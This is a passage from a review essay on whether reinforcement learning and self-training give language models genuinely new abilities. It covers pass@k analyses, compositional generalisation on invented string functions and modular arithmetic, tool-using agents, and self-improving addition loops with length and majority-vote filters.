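Liu and colleagues made an earlier claim of new abilities in 2025 for ProRL, their recipe for training longer. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model limits how far training can go, so ProRL repeatedly resets the reference to let training go further.

According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL extended what the model could solve on puzzles about two-dimensional shapes made of letters, where the base model did poorly. But in Yang's test on competition mathematics, the problems ProRL's model could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve.

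These results are compatible, because an unfamiliar type of puzzle leaves more room for gains and a base model that already solves many competition problems has more solutions to lose. But Sun and colleagues point out that such evidence often comes from training on large, mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to tell what produced a gain. Their own experiment avoids this difficulty by using a single family of problems.

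### Gains alongside larger losses

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for new abilities during ordinary training, without partial credit. They sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B 256 times on each of 976 held-out mathematics and science problems. It solved 711 at least once and never solved the other 265. They then trained the model for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem, and retested it during training.

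After two passes, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems within 256 attempts. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that it could solve originally. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does create new reasoning ability, and that a falling pass@256 hides these gains because the losses are larger.

The size of the loss is clear, but the evidence for the gains is weaker. Pooling can't tighten the limit on these 265 problems, because the team selected them for having no successes. Some must have been problems that the base model could solve but happened to miss, and those would look like gains on a retest even if training had changed nothing.

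Chen and colleagues address this with an exact test. Suppose a problem's success rate stayed the same and the two rounds of 256 attempts produced one correct answer in total. That answer would fall in the later round half the time. Five correct answers would all fall in the later round only 3% of the time. The number of correct answers therefore shows how seriously to take a change:

| Correct answers behind the change | Gained after two passes | Gained by the end | Lost by the end |
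|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

(For gains, the table counts the trained model's correct answers, and for losses the base model's.)

Most of the early gains are based on only one correct answer in 256. If training had changed nothing, there would be about as many gains as losses, so chance can't explain 38 gains against 152 losses. Among changes based on at least five correct answers, losses outnumber gains by more than ten to one.

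The team also points out that the model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive checkpoints out of six. This makes a single lucky answer a less likely explanation, but a low, unchanging success rate would produce the same pattern. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.3% fails 256 attempts in a row 46% of the time. In six later tests of 256 attempts each, it would still have about a 73% chance of being solved in at least two consecutive tests. Sampling the unchanged base model another 256 times on each problem would have shown directly how many gains to expect by chance.

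Their explanation for the losses is more persuasive. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts probably has a high enough success rate that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can make success more reliable, but it can hardly raise pass@256, and it narrows the range of answers the model gives. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on the two larger test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

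To test this explanation, the team trained a version only on problems with no success in eight attempts, using a fixed penalty for wrong answers so that groups with no correct answers still affected training. Its pass@256 on those two sets rose above the base model's. This is the best evidence in the study that training can expand what a model solves, but it doesn't show that the model learned from problems it could never solve. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, but would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

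Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes:

| Test set | Base model, pass@256 | Trained model, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 63.3% |

The method mostly prevented the usual losses. The one large gain, on AIME 2025, was three problems out of 30, and each result comes from a single training run.

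### Agents that can use tools

All these models had to answer in one go. Zhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning may do more for agents, because an agent can use what it finds in one step to decide on the next. They extend pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. If T is zero, the agent has no tool and the measure equals ordinary pass@k.

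If an agent can search only once per run, then in principle even a large number of runs won't answer a question that needs two linked searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that director's nationality. Training an agent to link searches might therefore let it solve problems that repeated sampling could not.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, each with ten paragraphs to search. Half of the questions required linked searches. Of the 100 linked-search test questions described at the start, the trained agent became able to solve 5 and lost the ability to solve 1.

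If training had mainly taught the agent to connect searches, its advantage should appear only when it has enough rounds to do so. Zhai and colleagues' results at other limits don't show this:

| Rounds allowed | Solved by the base agent within 64 attempts | Solved by the trained agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 4 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 4 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 | 2 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 4 |

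The trained agent's lead was no larger with five rounds than with one. The base agent solved 67 of the 100 questions with a single search, so most of them didn't require two searches. In many cases the model may have already known the missing fact or guessed it.

Part of the gain may come from the trained agent answering more often. A separate set of comparison questions usually offers two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get nearly all of them right at least once in 64 attempts. With no searches allowed, the base agent solved 6 out of 100 and the trained agent solved 24. The base agent probably often failed to give a usable answer.

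Zhai and colleagues looked closely at the five newly solved questions. In each, the base agent had found the first piece of information but failed to use it properly in the second search, while the trained agent copied the needed name directly. This fits their explanation, but five cases are too few to establish it. If each of the six questions that only one agent solved had been equally likely to favour either agent, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. The result also depended on when training stopped. After 850 of the 1,000 steps, the trained agent solved 78 of the linked-search questions, only one more than the base agent.

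The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is statistically stronger. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the base model on one worked solution for each of the same 200 questions. On the linked-search test, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 9 questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, and missed 1 that the fine-tuned agent solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. In 64 attempts, the fine-tuned agent used about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base agent and 46 for the one trained by reinforcement learning.

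They attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both agents trained on the same questions. But they built the worked solutions from a fixed template, one per question, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning generated about 16,000 attempts of its own. Training on more varied solutions might have preserved more of the base agent's range.

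## Whether training teaches models to combine skills in new ways

Invented tasks let researchers control what a model has already learned, which they can't do with ordinary mathematics problems. Researchers choose which skills to teach the model and which combinations to leave out of its training, so if it later solves one of those combinations, it can't have copied the solution from the web.

Compositional generalisation means solving problems that require new combinations of separately learned skills. A model that can do this could go far beyond its training examples without learning any new individual skill. With 25 skills there are 625 possible two-step chains and nearly 10 million five-step chains, far more than anyone would put in a training set.

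### Chains of invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of characters. Each had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from the name what the function did.

In the first stage, the team showed the model a function's code, asked it to work out the output for a given string, and kept the correct workings. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these workings, so it had to learn what each function's name meant. In the second stage, they gave the model only the names and trained it with a variant of GRPO, rewarding correct final strings on either single functions or chains of two.

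One of the team's test problems asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function comes first:

1. func_2 removes the vowels, which leaves htk.
2. func_14 doubles every character, giving hhttkk.
3. func_10 makes the characters alternately lower and upper case, giving hHtTkK.

The model from the first stage answered hToEk, changing the case but ignoring the other two steps. After reinforcement learning on single functions, it answered hTk, leaving out the doubling. After reinforcement learning on two-function chains, it correctly answered hHtTkK, although it repeated itself in its working and at first doubled the wrong string.

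The trained model had never practised chains of three. The team also split the functions into two groups, using one for reinforcement learning and the other for testing. The model therefore knew each test function from the first stage but had never used it in a chain during reinforcement learning.

Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on chains of two functions and near zero on chains of three. A model that applied three functions in turn, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, would solve about 73% of the three-function chains, so errors on single functions can't explain the failure. Training on two-function chains raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four.

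Reinforcement learning on chains also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to three-function problems. Without this training, the model ignored the chain altogether in more than half of its failures and misread the chain's structure in more than a third. With it, the model no longer ignored the chain, and most of its failures came from applying a single function incorrectly.

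The team also tried supervised training on the same two-function problems. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, generated new answers and repeated the process. This raised accuracy on three-function chains by less than one point. Unlike in the comparisons by Yang and by Zhai and colleagues, both methods used the model's own attempts, so outside solutions can't explain the difference.

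The supervised version is also a selection loop, but only reinforcement learning taught the model to combine functions. This could be because reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, including those that skip a function, or because it draws new answers after every update. However, the two methods also had different batch sizes, and the supervised version's learning rate was 20 times higher, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

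### A new skill or a lost habit

If the model had learned something general about combining skills, it should also do better on other tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Countdown puzzles, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). They taught one model both the string functions and two-number Countdown problems, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string problems.

On three-number puzzles, this model scored about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions, and 35% after training that included two-function chains. On four-number puzzles, the version trained on chains scored about 6% and the others almost nothing. A model that had learned to chain string functions but had never learned the two-number puzzles failed completely. The gain from 17% to 35% is too large to be due to the choice of 128 test puzzles, but it doesn't show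 exactly what carried over from the string training. The model may have learned a general principle for combining skills, or only a habit of working through every part of a problem before answering.

Results from repeated sampling also suggest that the model acquired a new ability. On chains of five functions, the trained model led the first-stage model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points (a net gain of about 64 of the 256 problems) with roughly 1,000 attempts. On chains of one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as it did in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. Yuan and colleagues argue that those comparisons found no new abilities because the base models could already solve most of the test problems.

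However, the first-stage model may be a misleading starting point. Each of its 116,000 training examples involved only one function, which could have taught the model to stop after applying one. Llama's pretraining text almost certainly included code with nested function calls, so the original model had probably learned to apply the inner function first. Reinforcement learning on chains may have restored this ability after the first stage suppressed it.

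A simple check would be to put a few worked chains in the first-stage model's prompt. If it then solved new chains well, most of the gain would be elicitation. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) adds to the doubt by reporting that models combined skills better, without any combined examples, when the single-skill examples followed a format designed for joining. A model's failure to combine skills can therefore come partly from how it learned them.

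### When reinforcement learning didn't teach combination

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a less optimistic result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap round after 10, so 7 + 8 = 4. Each problem gives the eleven numbers new names, which makes memorised sums less useful. In some problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps and must find the result. In others, it gets the result and must find the starting number.

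The team fine-tuned models on two solution methods. One works forward through the steps, and the other works backward by undoing them. Some models saw only one method, and others saw both. The supervised examples had two to five steps, and the test problems had six to nine:

| Methods in the supervised examples | Number to find | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
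|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Result | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Start | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Result | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Start | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Result | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Start | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

A random guess is right one time in eleven, or 9%. Models that had seen only one method stayed close to 9% on problems that method didn't suit, and they never learned the other method through reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning greatly improved a method a model already had, provided the training problems were harder than the supervised examples. Models that had seen both methods also learned which one suited each kind of problem.

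The team then joined several problems so that the answer to each part appeared in the next. One group of models had supervised training on two-part problems, and another only on separate problems. Both then received reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The first group improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all, although it had learned to solve each kind of part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend an existing ability to combine skills but doesn't create one, which they note is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

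### What could explain the disagreement

The most important difference between the studies is probably the problems on which reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two functions, some of which their first-stage model could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three or more parts, where sound solutions were probably much rarer, leaving little to reinforce.

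Chains of string functions show the same dependence on the starting point. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four functions left accuracy below 3%. When the model first trained on solutions assembled from its own partial answers, its accuracy reached 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%. Direct reinforcement learning failed even with twice as many training tokens.

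Lucky guesses may also have made Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task harder to learn. Suppose a model combines the parts correctly in 1% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. With eleven possible answers, it will be right about 10% of the time, and nine out of ten rewarded attempts will be guesses. When the answer is a string, a guess is almost never right, so nearly every reward goes to an attempt that applied the functions. Both tasks favour proper combination on average, but the eleven-answer task gives a much noisier signal.

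Other differences between the two studies could also matter. Yuan and colleagues used a model about five times as large, trained it on 50,000 reinforcement-learning problems instead of 1,024, and did not penalize it for moving away from the starting model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied such a penalty and trained only a small set of added parameters.

Two experiments would do much to settle the question. The first would give Krishnamurthy and colleagues' second group reinforcement learning on two-part problems, still without supervised examples of them. If the group learned to combine skills, the two results would agree, and the difficulty of the starting problems would explain the earlier failure. If it didn't, even though some of its attempts combined the parts correctly, supervised examples of combinations would seem necessary, at least for a small model. The second experiment would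 start Yuan and colleagues' model on chains of three to five functions. Both experiments should check the models' working to count how often they already combine skills correctly before this training.

### Which examples help in each phase

Even if reinforcement learning can teach combination by itself, supervised examples may make it much easier. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions to find out which examples help in each phase of training. They also varied how information passes between functions. For example, the third function in a chain might receive only the first function's output, or the outputs of the first two joined together.

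The researchers first fine-tuned a model on chains of three functions, then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. On new chains of four, the fine-tuned model scored 4.8%. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. Reinforcement learning also improved performance on single functions by 43.7 points in a model trained only on chains of three. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on combined tasks helps with individual skills more than training on individual skills helps with combined tasks.

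Kong and colleagues explain this by arguing that supervised examples always show a skill in the same few surroundings, so the model may learn whole sequences without learning where one skill ends and another begins. Reinforcement learning makes the model try variations. Suppose a useful step appears in a share p of attempts, that attempts with the step succeed at rate a and those without it at rate b, and that the overall success rate is r. Among successful attempts, the step's share is higher by

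p(1 − p)(a − b)/r.

Suppose a model takes a certain step in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 50% of the attempts with that step and 5% of those without it. Then it succeeds in 9.5% of all attempts, and about 53% of the successful ones include the step. This is the reweighting argument from the theory of selection, applied to one step of an answer.

The model also needs to have met the individual skills during supervised training. Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the supervised examples in one version but included all of them in reinforcement learning:

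| Supervised examples | New chains of two, before → after reinforcement learning | New chains of three, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All functions included | 30% → 67% | 22% → 55% |
| Four functions missing | 24% → 52% | 15% → 36% |

After reinforcement learning, the two versions did almost equally well on chains that appeared in training, with at least 96% correct, so a test using only those chains would not have shown the difference between them.

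In another experiment, the team removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning problems only, and accuracy fell on chains that used them. Putting the functions back on their own did little for longer chains, but putting them back inside chains largely restored performance. Yuan and colleagues' model could chain functions that it had never used during reinforcement learning, so practice with a particular function isn't necessary. Such practice may still help a great deal, since their model failed on about 70% of three-function chains.

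Kong and colleagues got the best results on new chains when the supervised and reinforcement-learning phases used entirely different combinations, and the worst when the supervised examples already covered every combination used in reinforcement learning. They attribute this to exploration beyond the supervised examples. But if the two sets are the same size, using different combinations in each also gives the model more distinct combinations in total, which could produce part of the benefit. An experiment would have to hold that total fixed to separate the two effects.

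### Controlling pretraining as well

All these experiments began with models that other organisations had pretrained on largely unknown text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. The team knew every quantity in a problem and how each depended on the others, so they could largely exclude lucky guesses by counting an answer as correct only if every step was right.

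Pretraining covered problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. The team then applied reinforcement learning to problems from one of four ranges and measured the effect on pass@128:

- On problems with two to ten operations, no version improved pass@128, though pass@1 rose. The base model already solved nearly all of these within 128 attempts, so there was little room for improvement.
- Training on 11 to 14 operations, where the base model sometimes succeeded, improved pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never did.
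- The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

The team calls the useful range the model's edge of competence, and reports that pass@128 improved by up to 42% when the training problems fell within it. The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are the strongest evidence of acquisition, because the base model nearly always failed on them and this version's reinforcement learning included no problems of that length. In the terms used at the start, these are mainly harder instances, since the model has to combine more of the same operations.

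Zhang, Neubig and Yue think their result reconciles the two sides. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested familiar kinds of problem, while others found some on unfamiliar tasks because the models had room to improve. This fits Yuan and colleagues' results and would also explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' second group learned nothing from problems with three to five parts. It doesn't explain why trained models lose solutions they once had, as Yang and Chen and colleagues found.

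The team also tested how much pretraining on a subject a model needs before reinforcement learning can help. They wrote the same kinds of problem in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of every length in one setting, but only two-operation problems in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1%, the model succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

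That threshold may not apply to large models. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% of this pretraining is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice with very simple problems. A model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would get the same amount if the subject made up only 0.001% of its text. Because the total amount of pretraining data never changed, the experiment can't show whether models need a minimum share or a minimum amount.

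Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, many developers add a phase called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text but on material closer to the later tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that dividing a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning outperformed using it all for reinforcement learning by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Giving most of the budget to mid-training worked best for problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a larger share for reinforcement learning worked better for problems with 15 to 20. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct final answers raised pass@1 by another 4 to 5 points on those longer problems.

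### Longer problems, new combinations and new strategies

A longer chain is an easy kind of new combination, because the output of each function becomes the input of the next. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated structure from length on Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree. In (8 + 2) × (7 − 3), two small calculations meet at the end. In 50 − (3 × (4 + 2)), nearly all the calculation is on the right. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and produced tree shapes they hadn't practised. They mastered balanced trees before lopsided ones. Even among trees with the same number of levels, they remained unreliable on those with most of the calculation on the right, so the shape of a combination matters as well as its length.

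*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately on harder problems of a familiar kind, new combinations of skills, and new strategies, based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. The researchers generated mathematics problems from 40 templates, covering subjects from algebra to logic puzzles, and trained Qwen models on selected kinds.

A model might train on counting the rectangles inside an octagon and then be tested on a harder instance, the same problem with a twelve-sided figure. It might also train separately on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, then be tested on a new combination, finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. For example, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1. This is harder than passing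 a string from one function to another because the model has to apply the idea of a common divisor to a new kind of object.

In tests of new strategies, the familiar method becomes impractical. A model might learn to count the words it can form from a few letters by listing cases. The test problem is then to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies each of three letters. A quicker method than listing cases is to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that use one letter n times. For n = 5, that gives 243 − 3 = 240.

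Training clearly improved performance on harder instances, but it helped only to a limited extent with new combinations of skills and little or not at all with problems that needed new strategies. The last result matches Krishnamurthy and colleagues' finding that models taught one method didn't discover the other.

The weak results on combinations don't contradict Yuan and colleagues' findings. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained their models on the separate skills. Yuan and colleagues, who also got little from training on single functions, suggest that this training gave the OMEGA models no incentive to combine skills. To test this, researchers could train on some of OMEGA's combinations and test on others. Since OMEGA requires the skills to interact, success there would be better evidence that models can combine skills in general than success on longer string chains.

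### From artificial tasks to ordinary mathematics

Some of these findings hold outside toy problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing mathematics problems so that the second can't be solved without the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems with ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The models also improved on standard tests. This suggests that practising combinations helps larger models, but the links between problems are still artificial, and nobody knows which similar chains were in the models' pretraining data.

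Kong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in released models by comparing two versions of Qwen3-4B on 643 mathematics problems. They found that the version tuned further for reasoning used a greater variety of short skill sequences. This variety could reflect new combinations, but it doesn't show that the other version couldn't produce them. Comparing two released models also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

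The general pattern is more likely to carry over than the details. The success rates, the 1% threshold and the best division of computing time all come from particular small models and tasks. In ordinary mathematics, skills have no agreed boundaries, and part of the difficulty is deciding which ones a problem needs. A string problem names its functions and gives their order, so it tests only whether a model can carry out a combination it has been given.

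## Self-training on steadily harder problems

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, is the best-known selection loop that went far beyond its starting point. The program was given the rules of Go but no human games, and it began by playing random moves against itself. In each position it searched through many continuations, and training then moved its initial guesses towards the results of the search. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

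Go made this possible because its rules decide who has won every finished game, which gave the program a perfect verifier that needed almost no computation. The program also played against itself, so the games became harder exactly as fast as it improved. A player wins half of its games against itself on average, and that is the success rate at which each result carries the most information. The program therefore never faced the unbroken failures that leave GRPO without a training signal.

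Most language tasks offer neither advantage. Zelikman and colleagues brought the loop to language models with STaR in 2022, but they relied on problems whose answers they already knew. To go further, a loop needs a supply of harder problems and some way to get mostly right answers to them.

### One digit at a time

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, gave their models correct answers only for easy problems. They mostly used a small model with 14 million parameters and trained it from scratch, so they knew every sum it had seen. It began with two million correct sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits, all written backwards with the units first. Each round then had three steps:

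1. A program generates 50,000 sums that are one digit longer than any so far.
2. The model answers each sum once, and its answers become the training labels, whether they are right or wrong.
3. The model trains on everything collected so far, with half of the examples coming from the newest batch.

After 84 such rounds, the model could still add almost perfectly, now with 100-digit numbers. With the same loop, models that could at first copy or reverse strings of up to 10 digits progressed to strings of more than 120.

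This loop has no filter, so the reweighting formula can't explain why it works. It works because the same parameters handle sums of every length. A model that has mastered 16-digit sums also gets most 17-digit sums right, and its accuracy falls off only at greater lengths. Training it on its own 17-digit answers helps it master that length and increases the length at which its accuracy falls off. Lee and colleagues found that after more rounds of training, models could handle sums that went more digits beyond their training data than earlier models could.

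During the loop, the researchers' main job is to choose the next length. If they increase the length too much at once, most of the labels are wrong. They also tried larger steps, adding every length at which the model was more than 99% accurate, and the model then needed far fewer rounds. But measuring that accuracy requires correct answers to the longer sums, which they acknowledge would usually be unavailable in practice.

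### How errors build up, and how filters stop them

Addition is harder for a model when it writes the leading digit first. The sum 499 + 500 is 999, while 499 + 501 is 1000. Changing the last digit of the question can change every digit of the answer, so the model has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. When Lee and colleagues ran the unfiltered loop on ordinary addition, starting from 1 to 10 digits, accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed.

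They call this an error avalanche. Wrong labels at one length make the model less accurate at the next, which puts more wrong labels into the following batch. Even if each round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, only 43% of the original accuracy would be left after 84 rounds.

The team tested how much error the loop could tolerate by planting wrong answers in round 5 or round 20 of backward addition and continuing for five more rounds. The model tolerated a certain share of errors before breaking down, and that share was higher in round 20 than in round 5. Mistakes like the model's own, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more damage than random numbers, perhaps because random numbers contain no pattern to learn. The model also memorised its mistakes, and its accuracy on wrongly labelled sums fell as training went on. It could still get longer sums right if the errors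 were rare enough for it to treat them as exceptions.

The team tested two filters that don't use the correct answers. One rejects any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch, because wrong answers to unfamiliar problems are often too short, with digits dropped or steps skipped. With this filter, the model's accuracy on ordinary addition stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

The other filter is a majority vote. The team trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. There are many ways to get a multiplication wrong, so models that make different mistakes rarely agree on a wrong product. The vote also discards most problems. If the five models erred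 independently, at least four would agree on the right product only about 3.5% of the time. This matters little when a program can easily generate new problems.

The models started with products of five-digit numbers. Without filtering, they reached only 13.7% accuracy on six-digit numbers after seven rounds. With both filters, they were almost perfect on nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds. This worked only because the models wrote out the intermediate steps, since without them a model can't manage even slightly longer products and the self-training can't start.

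Lee and colleagues also compared the vote with a program that checked every move and the end point of a route through a maze. They trained models to find routes of up to nine steps, then lengthened the routes by one step per round. Training collapsed without a filter, but the models reached 30 steps when the data was filtered by a unanimous vote among three models. Filtering with the program worked about as well. A vote can't remove a mistake that all the models share, but such mistakes seem to have been rare on these mazes.

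All these results concern harder instances of a known task. The first two million sums already contain everything needed to work out the rules of addition, and the loop trains the model to apply them to longer sums.

### Building hard answers from easy ones

Progress of this kind depends on how far the model can already go beyond its training examples. *Compositional Self-Improvement* reports a test in which the model started with ordinary sums of three to seven digits, whereas the model of Lee and colleagues had started with sums of up to ten. The test used the same length filter and also lengthened the sums by one digit at a time. The model learned nine-digit sums in the first round and nothing longer in the remaining 15. Most of its answers to ten-digit sums were wrong, and the filter couldn't catch wrong answers of the right length.

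The paper's own method divides each hard problem into parts that the model can already solve, then joins the answers. For 1133 + 2244, the model works out 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and a fixed rule joins them into 3377. The model then trains on the whole problem with that answer and learns to solve it without dividing it. People specify how to divide the problems and join the answers.

The researchers tried this with 14.2-million-parameter models on three tasks: finding a route through a chain of rooms drawn as a grid, adding numbers, and finding the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. For comparison, they ran the same schedule with labels the model produced by attempting the whole problem directly.

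| Task | Starting size | Final size | Accuracy with direct labels | Accuracy with labels built from parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 1 room | 13 rooms | 0% | 80.9% |
| Addition | 3–7 digits | 23 digits | 0% | 93.7% |
| Longest run | 6–10 symbols | 83 symbols | 75.9% | 97.6% |

(Each accuracy is an average over all sizes above the starting range, after 12 rounds for routes and 8 for the other tasks.)

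Accuracy was lower at the largest sizes. The final models solved 47% of the grids with 13 rooms and 80% of the 23-digit sums.

### Three ways in which the method fails

*Weak components.* A route through several rooms is right only if the part through each room is right. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with the 80.9% in the table, while one that started with 79.9% ended with 19.4%. The weaker model got 21.4% of the rooms wrong when it built its first labels. If those errors were independent, 38% of the two-room labels should have been wrong (1 − 0.786²), almost exactly the share the researchers found. At 13 rooms, 77% of the weaker model's labels were wrong, compared with 5% of the stronger model's.

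A joining rule can produce wrong labels even when the model solves every part correctly. For example, 1160 + 2245 splits into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Joining the two answers gives 33105, but the correct sum is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should have been carried into the 33. Without a filter, 61% of the first-round labels were wrong, and average accuracy on the longer sums ended at 33.5%. The 93.7% in the table comes from a version that rejected every sum with a carry across a join. The model trained on the remaining sums could also solve sums with such carries, probably because it had learned carrying within the parts and could apply it at any position.

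The longest runs in the strings 01111 and 11200 are four and two symbols. Joined together, the strings contain six 1s in a row, but the rule takes the longer of the two original runs and gives four. A filter can reject such cases, but then no labeled example contains a run longer than those in the starting strings. Accuracy averaged 97.6%, but it was close to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either part. More rounds can't fix this, because they produce more labels with the same gap.

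The filters on carries and runs each removed an entire class of problem from training. The model could still solve the missing addition problems, where it had to use a familiar operation in a new position, but it failed on long runs, which required an answer larger than any it had trained on.

### Whether the trained model outgrows its parts

The researchers also tested the starting model without further training, giving it the parts of each problem separately and joining its answers with the same rule. If this works as well as the trained model, the loop has only taught the model to do in one pass what it could already do in pieces.

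This comparison also included a more practical task, writing chains of Bash commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. One command might take the first five lines of a text, and the next might sort them. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, first learned 119 commands separately. It then had three rounds of training on chains of two, three and four commands.

| Task | Starting model, whole problem | Starting model, parts joined by the rule | Trained model, whole problem |
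|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, 2–13 rooms | 0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Longest run, 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| Chains of 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |

For routes and commands, the joining rule is always valid, and joining the parts worked better than the trained model. A reader who compared only the first and last columns would credit the loop with an ability that the starting model mostly had when the problem was divided correctly. For addition, the rule often fails, and the trained model did far better than the procedure that had labelled its training data. This is the strongest sign in the study of a model outperforming the source of its labels, but it depended on people knowing when the rule fails and filtering out those cases.

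Part of the gain on commands came from the model no longer answering so many multi-step instructions with a single command, which it did for about 70% of them before the loop. The model of Yuan and colleagues similarly stopped after one function when it had been trained only on single functions. After the loop, accuracy was 88% on chains whose commands had appeared in the training chains, but 46% on chains made only of commands that the model had been trained on separately, although it could still write each of those commands by itself.

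The warm-up that made reinforcement learning work on the chains of four string functions mentioned earlier also used labels built from parts. These labels don't all have to be correct. On chains of five functions, only 77% of the warm-up answers were right, but reinforcement learning then reached 19.2% accuracy. Without the warm-up, the model never produced a correct answer.

The warm-up mattered less when the starting model could already solve some of the problems. On Python programs that combine three functions, the starting model succeeded 3.3% of the time. Direct reinforcement learning raised this to 54.3%, and the version with a warm-up reached 55.6% with half the tokens. The warm-up saved computation without clearly raising the final success rate.

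### Users as a filter

A selection loop can arise without anyone intending it. People use a model, publish the answers that worked and discard the rest, and a later model trains on web text that includes those answers. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated this process, replacing the users with a program that checked whether each of the model's plans solved its task.

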